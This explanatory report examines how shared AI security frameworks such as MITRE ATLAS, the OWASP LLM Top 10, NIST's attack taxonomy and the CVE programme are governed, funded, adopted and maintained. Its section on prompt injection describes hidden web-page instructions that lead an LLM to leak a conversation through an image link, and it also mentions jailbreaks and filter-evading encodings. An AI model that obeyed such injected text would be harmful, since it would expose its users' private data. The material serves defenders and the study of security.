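# How shared AI security frameworks are adopted and maintained

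## What a shared AI security framework is and who keeps the main ones

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the data and software around them, from people who want to steal from them, corrupt them or turn them against their users. A shared AI security framework is a published catalogue, risk list, control set or standard that many organisations use for the same part of AI security. A bank and a hospital group may build different chatbots and still face the same attack. If both know the attack by the same name and can look up how others have dealt with it, neither has to work out a response from scratch.

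Each framework has a steward, the body that holds final responsibility for its content and continuity. Three American stewards come up often: MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government; OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that relies on volunteers; and NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) and *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), from an industry consortium called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), both start from these stewards' work but find it incomplete, partly because the three bodies have different aims.

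### The kinds of framework

A threat catalogue is a structured list of attacker techniques with real or demonstrated cases. The best-known one for AI is MITRE ATLAS, which began in 2020 as a matrix that MITRE built with Microsoft, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Each column of the matrix is a tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that stage (such as a first foothold or stolen data), and lists the techniques for achieving it. The September 2025 edition had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, as well as 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

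A ranked risk list is much shorter and is meant to show which risks rank highest. OWASP publishes a Top 10 for applications that use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text. In the 2026 edition, prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and then "excessive agency", which means giving a system more freedom or permissions than its task needs. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists all ten. OWASP also keeps a companion list for agentic applications, in which an AI system takes actions through software tools with little human supervision.

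NIST's main contribution on attacks against AI is a terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the known attacks and defines terms for them. A control set, by contrast, is a list of protective measures, or controls, that an organisation can check its own systems against. NIST's control overlays for AI adapt measures from SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit with corporate members, has written an AI Controls Matrix for a similar purpose.

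CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that vendors, scanners and customers can all use the same identifier for it. A prompt injection flaw in a specific product can receive a CVE number, but prompt injection in general cannot, because it is a class of attack and not a flaw in a particular piece of software.

Formal standards come from recognised standards bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Their committees write the core of each standard as requirements, so an auditor can check an organisation against it line by line. A document can have "standard" in its title without being a formal standard. For example, in September 2026 OWASP, a volunteer community rather than a recognised standards body, announced the Agent Control Standard, a donated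 text on restraining AI agents while they run.

### Prompt injection in three frameworks

An LLM takes in its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it needs as one run of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts it should follow. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that the model will treat as an instruction. In one scenario from OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a user asks an LLM to summarise a web page, and hidden instructions on the page cause the model to insert an image that links to an outside address, leaking the private conversation. The address can carry text from the conversation, and when the user's software fetches the image, it sends that text to whoever runs the server.

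ATLAS lists the attack as AML.T0051. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* defines it as crafting malicious prompts that make an LLM act in unintended ways, and adds that it can give an attacker a foothold for later steps. ATLAS divides the attack into three sub-techniques. *Direct* covers prompts that the attacker types as a user. *Indirect* covers the web page case, where the prompt arrives through a separate source that the model reads, such as a database or a website. *Triggered* covers prompts that take effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's environment, which attackers often use against AI agents.

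ATLAS also has a maturity field that grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and "realized", the top grade, means that attackers have used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the data, lists prompt injection as realized and links it to a mitigation, logging what an AI system receives and does. CoSAI said in July 2025 that ATLAS had more than 80 techniques "observed in production environments". This is a common overstatement, since the "feasible" grade implies that some techniques had been shown to work only in research.

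An analyst who investigates the web page leak can therefore label it AML.T0051.001, compare it with other cases and see which steps tend to follow. Analysts get less help with defence. CoSAI complained that ATLAS lacked the defensive playbooks that make MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, useful in practice. On D3FEND, a sister site where MITRE links attacks to defences, the pages for direct and indirect injection have no such links, and MITRE asks readers to contribute them.

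OWASP writes for the people who build applications. Its 2025 entry, LLM01, pairs attack scenarios with numbered measures that a developer can put directly into a test plan. The seventh, for example, is to run regular penetration tests that treat the model as an untrusted user. According to the security vendor Invicti (2026), the 2026 edition widened the entry to cover attacks that cross between media (such as an instruction inside a picture), injected text that persists in a system's memory, and the damage an agent can do once an attacker has manipulated it.

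Practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's ranking for the third edition running, although fairly few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In 2026, OWASP compared the expert vote with incident data for the first time. Invicti notes that the two disagreed in places and that the vote is still the main basis for the ranking. First place therefore reflects a judgement about what deserves attention, not how often the attack happens. The low number of recorded incidents may mean that attacks are rare or merely that they are poorly recorded.

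NIST's taxonomy is less directly useful to someone trying to stop a leak. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, it classifies attacks by whether they target a system's privacy, integrity or availability, by what the attacker is able to do and reach, and by how much the attacker knows about the way the model learns. Under this scheme, the web page leak is an indirect prompt injection against privacy by someone who controls a source the model reads but has no access to the model itself. The taxonomy pairs each category with mitigations and an assessment of their limits. It is most useful to people who write other documents, such as test reports, contracts and standards, and need "indirect prompt injection" to mean the same thing in all of them.

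Such definitions can be contested. An earlier edition classed jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get a model to break its own safety rules, as direct prompt injection. Willison (2024), a software developer who often writes on the subject, called this a misclassification. Any count of prompt injection incidents will be higher if it includes jailbreaks.

### Stewards, money and legal force

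The table covers the AI frameworks of MITRE, OWASP and NIST that have a dated release or draft from 2025 or 2026.

| Framework | Steward | Source of money | Who may contribute | Latest version | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE | MITRE, with support from companies in its research centre | Anyone may submit | Monthly releases; 2026.05 is dated 27 May 2026 | None |
| Top 10 for LLM applications | OWASP | Company sponsors and unpaid time | Anyone, through open meetings and project work | 2026 edition, 3 August 2026 | None |
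| Agent Control Standard | OWASP | As above | As above | 1 September 2026 | None |
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy | NIST | US federal budget | NIST's author team; anyone may comment on drafts | Final: AI 100-2e2025, March 2025. Draft: SP 2400-102e2026, 9 November 2026 | Voluntary |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | US federal budget | As above | Preliminary draft, open for comment until 30 January 2026 | Voluntary |

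The newest document here is the draft by Hamin and colleagues (2026), a team from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. It concentrates on attacks against agentic systems and has a separate index of them so that other documents can cite a single attack precisely (NIST, 2026). The draft uses "SI" where the 2025 edition had "AI". The Trump administration refers to AI as "super intelligence" (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*), and NIST's new documents use the same term.

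NIST issues these texts as voluntary, but others can make them binding. US procurement rules already oblige federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, which Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* cites as a precedent for NIST's newer AI drafts. A text can also become influential without a rule requiring its use. The draft Cyber AI Profile, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The legal commentary in Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use the profile as a benchmark of reasonable care.

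The other frameworks are funded differently. The US federal government has paid for CVE for most of its history. ISO works through national standards bodies and sells its standards, while ETSI relies largely on members' fees and gives its standards away. Following an ISO or ETSI standard is voluntary too, until a law or contract refers to it.

### The life of an entry

An entry usually starts when someone outside the organisation that maintains the framework sees an attack, or makes one work in a laboratory, and sends in a description. MITRE's September 2025 update to ATLAS included a case study that a user had submitted and techniques for agentic AI that MITRE had developed with Zenity, a security company. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has since built new submission workflows for techniques, mitigations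 and case studies. They thank sixteen organisations for contributions to the latest phase of work, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and HCA Healthcare.

The stewards differ most in how they review proposed changes. MITRE decides what goes into ATLAS, while OWASP's contributors vote on its ranking. NIST publishes a draft, takes comments (until 18 December 2026 for the new taxonomy) and then issues a final text. CoSAI's governing board must approve its papers. A published entry normally gets a fixed identifier, and other people's tools and reports come to depend on it, so a good steward also publishes a record of changes. MITRE publishes human-readable and machine-readable versions of this record for ATT&CK.

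Revisions range from small corrections to changes that force users to redo work. According to the planning note to Vassilev (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST uploaded a corrected PDF of its 2025 taxonomy within weeks, largely to update the authors' affiliations, and two months later recorded an error to fix in a future revision. In April 2026 MITRE split one of ATT&CK's tactics, Defense Evasion, into two. Anyone who had sorted detection rules under the old tactic had to re-sort them, and MITRE's release notes, *Updates* (2026), refer users to guidance on making the change.

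A steward retires an entry by marking it as no longer current, and sometimes later restores it. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11 of ATT&CK, nine versions earlier. The same release added prompt injection to ATT&CK, the Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) reported in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*. Maintenance is the continuing work of reviewing submissions, then correcting, updating and retiring entries.

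### Adoption, citation and certification

Adopting a framework means using it in security work. A team has adopted ATLAS if it labels incidents with ATLAS numbers or picks its next test from the ATLAS matrix, and would work differently if ATLAS disappeared. Naming ATLAS in a policy document is only citation, but the two are easy to confuse because citations are public and adoption mostly happens inside companies.

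Many of the figures that framework stewards publish do not measure adoption. OWASP (2026) reported over 10,000 downloads of its new LLM list within 48 hours and more than 30,000 project members, counted on LinkedIn, but these numbers only show interest. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* maps 51 risks to controls in 25 frameworks, but security teams may not act on any of these mappings. Working tools are better evidence. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, hosts the ATLAS techniques in a format for MISP, an open-source platform on which organisations exchange threat data, so an analyst can attach a technique to a live report. This shows that adoption is possible, but proving it would require reports that analysts have labelled with the techniques.

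Certification is an outside auditor's statement that an organisation met a set of requirements at the time of the audit. A company can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for managing AI, but not to a catalogue of attacks, which has no comparable requirements to meet. A certificate doesn't show whether a company uses the standard every day or only gathered the paperwork for the audit.

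### Five views of who should run them

People in the field disagree about who should pay to maintain a shared framework and decide what goes in it. Some want a government to fund it, because everyone benefits and no single company has enough reason to bear the cost. Others prefer an open community of volunteer practitioners, who see new attacks early and don't answer to a budget or a client. Supporters of a company consortium argue that the firms building AI systems have the money, the staff and the knowledge of how those systems fail. Supporters of a standards body backed by law argue that most organisations will act only on a text that carries legal consequences and comes from a recognised procedure. Others would give the central role to confidential groups, because victims of attacks will tell trusted peers what they would never publish.

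## Why a framework depends on people outside the body that wrote it

The five views are competing answers to one problem. A steward can write a framework with its own staff, but it needs other people to make the framework useful and keep it accurate. They have to report attacks, build the entries into tools and courses, use the same labels, and notice when an entry no longer fits the systems it describes. Most of the people who could do this work have no duty to the steward, and often no budget for it.

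### What outsiders supply

The steward of a threat catalogue usually can't see the attacks that organisations see on their own chatbots. MITRE's staff can test a technique in a laboratory, but they can grade it as "realized" in ATLAS only after they learn of a real incident from whoever suffered or investigated it. Victims have reasons not to report an attack, since a report takes staff time, may embarrass the company and mainly helps others. An organisation with poor logs may not notice the attack at all. A catalogue built on reports will therefore lean towards attacks seen by organisations that are well equipped to detect them and willing to report them.

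In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts where progress on AI security matters most. Trusted systems for sharing threat information and incident reports ranked second, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets. The group was small, and several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The ranking is informed opinion, but it suggests that people in the field see the lack of evidence from incidents as a problem.

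Evidence in a catalogue only protects people once someone acts on it. For example, a software company has to add a test for prompt injection to its scanner, and a trainer has to include the attack in a course. One such effort can serve many users. When CIRCL put the ATLAS techniques into a format for MISP, the other organisations on that platform no longer had to do it themselves. Gekker and colleagues point out that even where a technical fix exists, problems with distribution, integration, staff capacity and cost can delay or prevent its adoption. Their experts rated an open, curated hub of trusted tools, guidance and teaching material as the most cost-effective project, ahead of any new technical defence.

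A shared vocabulary is of little use if only one person uses it. An analyst who adds ATLAS numbers to private notes can organise them better, but can compare cases only with organisations that use the same numbers. A buyer can compare two suppliers' test results only if both tested against the same list.

Entries go stale because the systems they describe change. Advice on prompt injection written for a chatbot that only answers questions is incomplete for an agent that can send email. People who try to apply the entry to a new system are the most likely to notice the gap. The most detailed entries go stale fastest. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* divides attacks into objectives, techniques, subtechniques and procedures. A procedure is the exact method, such as a particular way of encoding a malicious instruction so that a filter misses it. The report does not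 catalogue procedures because there are too many and they change too quickly. Yet engineers need this level of detail to write detection rules, which makes procedures the easiest part of a catalogue to put to use.

### Network effects and the adoption threshold

Economists use the term network effect for a product that becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, give the telephone as the clearest example, and an incident label becomes more useful in much the same way as more organizations adopt it. The effect can also be indirect. People buying a personal computer in the 1980s cared how many others had the same type, because software companies wrote more programs for popular machines. Makers of security scanners have the same reason to support the frameworks that most of their customers use.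 Katz and Shapiro also describe car buyers who avoided foreign makes because few garages had experience servicing them. Users of a framework similarly depend on consultants, trainers and auditors who know it well.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers must decide whether to buy a product before they know how many others will. A buyer is willing to pay r + v(y), where r is the product's basic worth to that buyer and v(y) is the extra value of a network with an expected y users. More than one expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling. If buyers expect a product to dominate, they will pay more for it, and it will dominate.

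A constructed example shows how this applies to a framework. Suppose that 100 organisations are considering the same one, and count every amount per year in the same unit. Each organisation gains 1 from using the framework by itself, say from a better test plan, and a further 0.05 for every other organisation that uses it. With n other users, the gain is 1 + 0.05n. Use of the framework costs 3, mostly in staff time. An organisation breaks even when 1 + 0.05n = 3, so it joins only if n is at least 40. (Assume that an organisation that exactly breaks even will join.)

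| Other users (n) | Gain | Net result if the cost is 3 | Net result if the cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 20 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 99 | 5.95 | 2.95 | 3.95 |

Two outcomes are stable. If nobody uses the framework, a lone adopter would lose 2, so nobody starts. If all 100 organisations use it, each is 2.95 better off than without it, so nobody leaves. Full adoption is worth 295 a year to the group, compared with zero if nobody adopts, but no single organisation can move the group from one outcome to the other. A framework can therefore fail even when everyone would be better off using it, and a low number of users is weak evidence of its quality.

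Tools lower the threshold by lowering the cost of using the framework. If a scanner vendor builds the framework into its product and the cost falls from 3 to 2, an organisation needs only 20 other users to break even. If the cost falls to 1, it breaks even with no other users. A steward can also lower the threshold by making the framework more useful to an organisation that uses it alone. With a cost of 3, raising the standalone gain from 1 to 2 also brings the threshold down to 20.

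A mandate raises the number of users. Suppose a regulator obliges 40 of the organisations to use the framework. With 40 other users, the next organisation breaks even and joins, the one after that gains slightly, and the remaining 58 follow. Each of the original 40 now has a net gain of 2.95, so they would stay even if the regulator withdrew the rule. A mandate on 30 would fail, because the next organisation would get a benefit of only 2.5 for a cost of 3. Nobody would follow, and the 30 would drop the framework as soon as they could. If tools also cut the cost to 2, a mandate on 20 organisations would be enough.

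Real organisations differ in how much they gain from a framework, which can help it spread. Suppose that 20 of the 100 are large companies that gain 3 from the framework on their own, another 20 gain 2, and the other 60 gain 1 as before. The large companies join without waiting for anyone. The next 20 then see 20 other users, gain 2 + 1 = 3, and join too. Once there are 40 users, the remaining 60 follow. No regulator has to intervene, but without the middle group, adoption would stop at 20, and an observer might conclude that only large companies need the framework.

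Adoption also depends on what each organisation expects the others to do. In *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard when a better one is available if firms have incomplete information, but not if they have identical preferences and complete information. If the 100 organisations in the example chose one after another and each knew the others' figures, the first could safely adopt because it could work out that the rest would follow. In practice, a head of security rarely knows how much a competitor values a framework. This is one reason a public commitment from a few well-known companies can be useful before any of them has made much use of it.

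Most organisations already use some older framework, so for them adoption means switching. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that when users have to switch gradually, the early ones bear a disproportionate share of the losses, since they spend the longest on a different standard from everyone else. In the example, the first adopter loses 2 a year until others arrive, while the fortieth loses only 0.05. This can delay a change that would benefit the whole group. Farrell and Saloner also found that a group may switch too readily, because users who move to a new standard don't bear the losses of those left on the old one.

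It is less certain how far these models can be relied on. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), a review of the research, found little systematic evidence to compare with the theory, and economists still dispute whether the QWERTY keyboard, the standard example, shows a market stuck with a poor design. The models also concern products that have to work together, such as modems or video players. A company can get some value from ATLAS even if no one else uses it, so for many users the threshold may be low. The threshold may also depend on who the other users are. A bank probably cares more about whether its suppliers and other banks use a framework than about the total number of users, so adoption could spread through finance but stall in health care. The histories of standards that spread or stalled are a better test of the theory than any calculation.

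### Who pays for upkeep

A framework with many users can still lack anyone to maintain it. Suppose an entry needs an update that costs $50 and is worth $2 to each of 100 users. The update is worth $200 in total, but no user would spend $50 alone to gain $2. If all 100 split the cost, each would pay $0.50 and come out $1.50 ahead. However, a user who refuses to pay still gets the full $2 benefit if the others go ahead, and if enough users refuse for this reason, the update isn't made.

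This is free riding, and the classic account of it is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the economist Mancur Olson. His dictionary article *collective action* (Olson, 2008), which restates the book's argument, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer benefits whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for the tariff, and his dues alone would almost certainly not determine whether it was adopted. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". That label overstates the argument, because Olson described several situations in which people do contribute.

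One case is when a single party gains far more than the rest. If the example also included a large vendor that sells a product built on the framework and gains 60 from the update, the vendor would pay the 50 itself and come out 10 ahead. The 100 users would get their 200 for nothing. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small", although here the vendor is also better off than it would be without the update.

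The arrangement lasts only as long as the vendor has a reason to update the framework. If the vendor drops its product or starts its own framework, nobody makes the update, even though it would still cost 50 and be worth 200 to everyone else. A steward with a single large funder runs the same risk. In April 2025, for example, the CVE programme's US government contract came close to lapsing.

The damage may not show at first. In the earlier example, 100 organisations all use the framework at a cost of 3 a year each. Suppose missed updates gradually reduce the value each one gets from every other user, because the shared labels fit current attacks less and less well. If that value falls from 0.05 to 0.03, each organisation still gains 3.97 and stays. If it falls to 0.02, each gains 2.98, just less than the cost. Some leave, which reduces the gain for the rest and gives them more reason to leave.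 The framework would lose more than half of its shared value with no drop in use and then quickly lose all its users, so a steward that tracks only the number of users would notice too late.

Even while the vendor keeps contributing, it funds only the updates it needs. Suppose an update costs the vendor 50 and is worth 40 to the vendor and 2 to each of 100 users. The update is worth 240 in total, but the vendor would lose 10 by making it. A framework that relies on one large contributor is therefore likely to cover attacks on that contributor's products better than other attacks.

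Olson also thought that small groups could act together. Two firms that share a benefit equally can bargain over who does what, and each gets half the value of anything it does for both, whereas each member of a group of a million gets a millionth. The few companies that build the most capable AI models could therefore agree on who maintains which entries far more easily than the many thousands of organisations that use those models.

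Large groups need selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Professional associations offer their members certification, referrals and insurance. A steward could offer contributors public credit, early access to drafts or a seat on the committee that decides what goes into the framework. In the example, any such benefit worth more than 0.5 to each user would persuade all of them to pay an equal share, if the steward could withhold it from those who didn't. Olson warned that established and well-placed groups have better access to selective incentives, so collective action tends to favour them. A local charity that uses a chatbot is unlikely to pay for early drafts or send someone to committee meetings, so attacks on organisations like it may get less attention.

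Standards bodies have a mixed record on free riding. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence of it in the development of 10BaseT, a standard for Ethernet networks. But they also note that firms often contribute valuable technology to open platforms, apparently because the gain from seeing their own design become the standard outweighs the temptation to hold back. People and companies do submit techniques to ATLAS and vote on OWASP's lists without pay. Olson's argument is more useful for identifying which work will go undone than for predicting that no one will help. People get credit for discovering new techniques but very little for checking whether a three-year-old entry is still accurate.

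### What carries over from the study of commons

Elinor Ostrom's work is the usual reply to pessimism about shared resources. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations without selling them or handing them to the state. She drew design principles from the cases that lasted, including clear limits on who may use the resource, monitoring of users, and penalties that start small and increase.

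A fishery fails through overuse because a fish that one boat catches is not there for the next. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, call such a resource subtractive and point out that most knowledge is not. The more people share useful knowledge, the greater the common good. Ten thousand downloads don't change a risk list. Restricting who may use it would protect nothing and lose the network effect, so the theory's case for limiting use doesn't carry over. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, also stresses that knowledge commons differ fundamentally from traditional ones. According to Sustaining Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons*, nobody yet knows how far principles derived from physical resources apply where there is no limit to reuse.

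Maintenance depends on the maintainers' time and attention, which other people can use up. Nadia Eghbal makes this case for open source software in *Working in Public* (2020). Copying code takes almost no effort, but somebody has to read each bug report, question and proposed change, and in many projects that is one person or a handful. Eghbal calls a contribution "extractive" when the effort of reviewing it outweighs the benefit to the project. Heartbleed, a serious flaw found in 2014 in the widely used OpenSSL software, drew public attention to how few people maintained it.

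The same can happen to a threat catalogue. Suppose a reviewer can check 20 submissions a week, and 20 arrive. Ten are good, and all 10 go in. After a publicity campaign, 60 arrive each week, and 15 are good. If the reviewer takes them in order of arrival, about 5 good ones get through, and the backlog grows by 40 a week. The catalogue receives more good material but improves half as fast. A steward that asks for wider participation also has to add reviewers or find a quick way to sort submissions.

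Some of Ostrom's principles apply again if attention is treated as the resource. A steward can let anyone read and use the framework while limiting who may submit to it, or in what form. It can also check how reliable each contributor has been and give priority to those with a good record. MITRE's new submission workflows for ATLAS may partly serve to save reviewers' attention, since a structured form takes less effort to review than an email. Hess and Ostrom add that a self-governing commons needs strong rules and a good deal of trust among its members. They list three typical threats to a knowledge commons, and a framework could face any of them: enclosure if a company moved shared entries into a paid product, degradation if duplicates and weak entries piled up, and lack of sustainability if the maintainers left and nobody replaced them.

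### Whether a strong single author can manage alone

A large company might argue that it needs no community, because it employs its own researchers, learns about attacks from its customers and can build the results into its own products. Cisco's framework of December 2025 is a good test of this argument. Its first release had 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus separate lists of 22 supply chain threats and 25 kinds of harmful content. Cisco's researchers call it "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date". In a comparison of frameworks that they scored themselves, it meets all seven criteria in full and ATLAS meets one. They also criticise ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. A company that doesn't have to wait for reports can describe attacks on groups of cooperating agents before many victims have come forward.

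Economic theory supports part of this. Farrell and Simcoe count an imposed standard as one of their four paths to compatibility, alongside open competition, negotiation in a standards body, and converters between rival systems. Its main advantage is speed, because one party can settle a question that might deadlock a committee. A vendor can also deal with the adoption threshold directly. If it builds its framework into a product that 40 organisations already use, they become the first 40 adopters with little effort. However, the quality of the result depends on who is in charge.

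A vendor's framework again depends on outsiders when it has to serve people who are not the vendor's customers. A rival company that labels its findings with Cisco's identifiers strengthens a competitor, so it has a reason to use something else. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would make sellers and buyers better off overall, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. Cisco's framework is new, and its researchers do favour compatibility. They propose extending STIX and TAXII, the established formats for exchanging threat information, so that other organisations' systems can carry Cisco's categories, but this can only work if those organisations agree.

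Forward-looking scenarios still need evidence. A researcher can imagine an attack on cooperating agents and describe it well, but a security team with a limited budget also needs to know whether anyone has carried it out. Cisco can answer from its own research and from what it has observed in use, which is more than most companies could offer but still only part of the evidence.

The report also contains errors of a kind that outside users are good at catching. The identifier OB-002 refers to data theft in the main text but to jailbreaks in the appendix. OB-005 is system manipulation in one place and persistence in the other, and AITech-1.3 also has two names. These errors are easy to make in a long document and easy to correct. But if two teams had labelled their incidents from different pages, their records would disagree, and they would find the mistake only when they compared them.

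Cisco's researchers write that "We alone cannot solve AI security", and they invite other practitioners to contribute to the taxonomy. They say that the first release doesn't yet fully cover the protective measures for each objective, and that standard controls, tests and data formats will require the wider community to work together. A company that wants a framework only for its own customers can reasonably write and maintain it alone, for as long as the work pays. A company that wants a shared framework needs other people's evidence and cooperation, though it can still keep the final decision. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a powerful decision-maker who first gathers information in a standards body often does better than one who chooses at once without it, and better than a body with no such decision-maker. MITRE already handles submissions to ATLAS in roughly this way.

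## The case for a publicly funded steward

Information about software flaws and attack techniques is a public good in the economic sense, because one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to make users pay. Such goods invite free riding, so supporters of a publicly funded steward conclude that a government should fund the work and a neutral non-profit with nothing to sell should do it.

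The CVE programme is the best test of this view because it has worked more or less this way since 1999. MITRE runs it under contract, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, pays for it. In a strategy paper, CISA (2025) argues that privatising CVE "would dilute its value as a public good". A software company that discloses a flaw helps its customers protect themselves but may lose money and reputation, so companies in control of the catalogue would have a reason to keep flaws out of it. CISA also warns that other arrangements can be unstable and give large funders too much influence. It compares software with cars, aircraft and medicines, where the public already expects government to be accountable for safety.

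Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, made the same case more bluntly in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*. Andersen writes that national cyber defence is impossible without a government-led system for identifying vulnerabilities, and that private bodies would put shareholder value ahead of national security. The shareholder point is a good argument against handing CVE to a software company, but a poor one against an independent non-profit, which has no shareholders.

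CISA also has a stake in this argument, because Andersen names the agency, not MITRE, as the neutral steward. The strategy paper discusses companies' conflicts of interest but not those of governments, whose intelligence agencies exploit software flaws as well as fix them. MITRE has said much less about who should be in charge. After the 2025 funding scare, it said only that it would work with its federal sponsors, the programme's board and the security community on continued support.

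### How CVE spread the work

Before CVE, each maker of security tools had its own names for flaws, so a customer with two scanners couldn't easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. MITRE published the first CVE list, with 321 entries, in September 1999, and in the early years it assigned most CVE numbers itself. Over the past decade the programme has moved much of this work to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which are software vendors, research groups and national agencies that assign numbers within an agreed scope. There were 453 CNAs in April 2025 (*Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*) and more than 530 by August 2026 (Government Executive, *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

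When a researcher finds a flaw in a product whose maker is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), the researcher reports it to the maker, which decides whether it counts as a vulnerability, assigns it a number and publishes the record. If no CNA covers the product, a "CNA of last resort" does this. Bodies called Roots recruit and oversee groups of CNAs, and CISA and MITRE sit above them as top-level Roots. CNAs work at their own expense, so the federal contract covers only part of the cost of running CVE.

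The arrangement gives vendors some of the power that CISA warns about, since they rule on flaws in their own products. The public steward adds a referee. The CVE Board (2026), the programme's advisory body, discussed such a case on 7 January 2026. A vendor at first did not accept that a report it had received described a vulnerability. Another CNA took the case to MITRE on the researcher's behalf, and MITRE put the two in contact. The second CNA eventually published the record, so the vendor's first answer didn't keep the flaw out of the catalogue. But board members complained that the programme handles disputes through long email threads between organisations, which are slow, hard to track and hard to scale.

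The steward of a shared framework has to be independent of the vendors, which supports having a neutral operator but doesn't mean that a single government has to fund it.

### The contract that nearly lapsed

On 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum wrote to the board that the CVE contract would soon expire, which might interrupt service. A board member leaked the letter almost at once, according to runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025). MITRE said that if the contract lapsed, it would add no new CVEs and the website would eventually go offline, though old records would remain available on GitHub. The service continued without interruption because CISA exercised an option that evening to extend the $57.8 million contract by 11 months, to 16 March 2026, as The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* reports.

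Hartman, then acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, said there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". This may be accurate for the last few days, since the option was already in the contract and CISA used it in time. It fits less well with Barsoum's statement that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which sounds as if somebody had to find money. But the phrase could also refer to paying for a contract in instalments, which US agencies routinely do.

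Later evidence supports the critics. Pete Allor, a board member, told CSO Online (*CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, 2026) that CVE used to compete with other projects for leftover money in CISA's budget. Allor is not neutral, because he co-founded a group that wants to change how CVE is run. If he is right, the programme had a funding problem for years and the late paperwork only exposed it. Either way, a delay in one Washington office could have stopped new CVE numbers from being issued worldwide.

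CVE's immediate funding danger has passed. The CVE Board (2026) heard on 21 January that there was no funding cliff in March and that operations and planning extended well beyond that date. CSO Online's sources say that CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the new contract, which one person close to the programme called "a mystery contract with a mystery number", is secret even from the board. A member asked to see it at both January meetings and was refused each time, with MITRE citing legal protections. A separate freedom of information request had gone unanswered by March.

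The secrecy weakens the case for public funding more than the near-lapse does. CISA bases its argument on accountability, yet the programme's advisers cannot find out how much money it has, how long the money will last or what MITRE must deliver in return. The 24-member board is largely advisory, and MITRE makes the final decisions. Allor argues that a programme that claims to serve the public good should explain how it measures that good.

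### More records, and the question of quality

The number of CVE records published each year has grown quickly. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 records for the year by 18 September 2026, about 260 a day, and that CVEForecast.org projected 96,000 by the end of December. In August 2025, a CISA official had described more than 40,000 in a single year as a sign of how far the programme had come. AI tools that find flaws account for part of the increase.

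CISA responded in September 2026 with a white paper on what it calls the "Quality Era" of CVE. The paper divides quality into four dimensions and proposes measures for each. SC Media (2026) describes these in detail.

| Dimension | Examples of the proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Programme governance | Time taken over decisions; conflicts of interest identified and resolved; partners' satisfaction and trust |
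| Participation | Number and diversity of active CNAs and Roots; participation in working groups; volume and quality of feedback |
| Data infrastructure | System uptime; speed of data interfaces; frequency of validation errors |
| Record content | Share of records that meet defined quality criteria; rate of corrections after publication |

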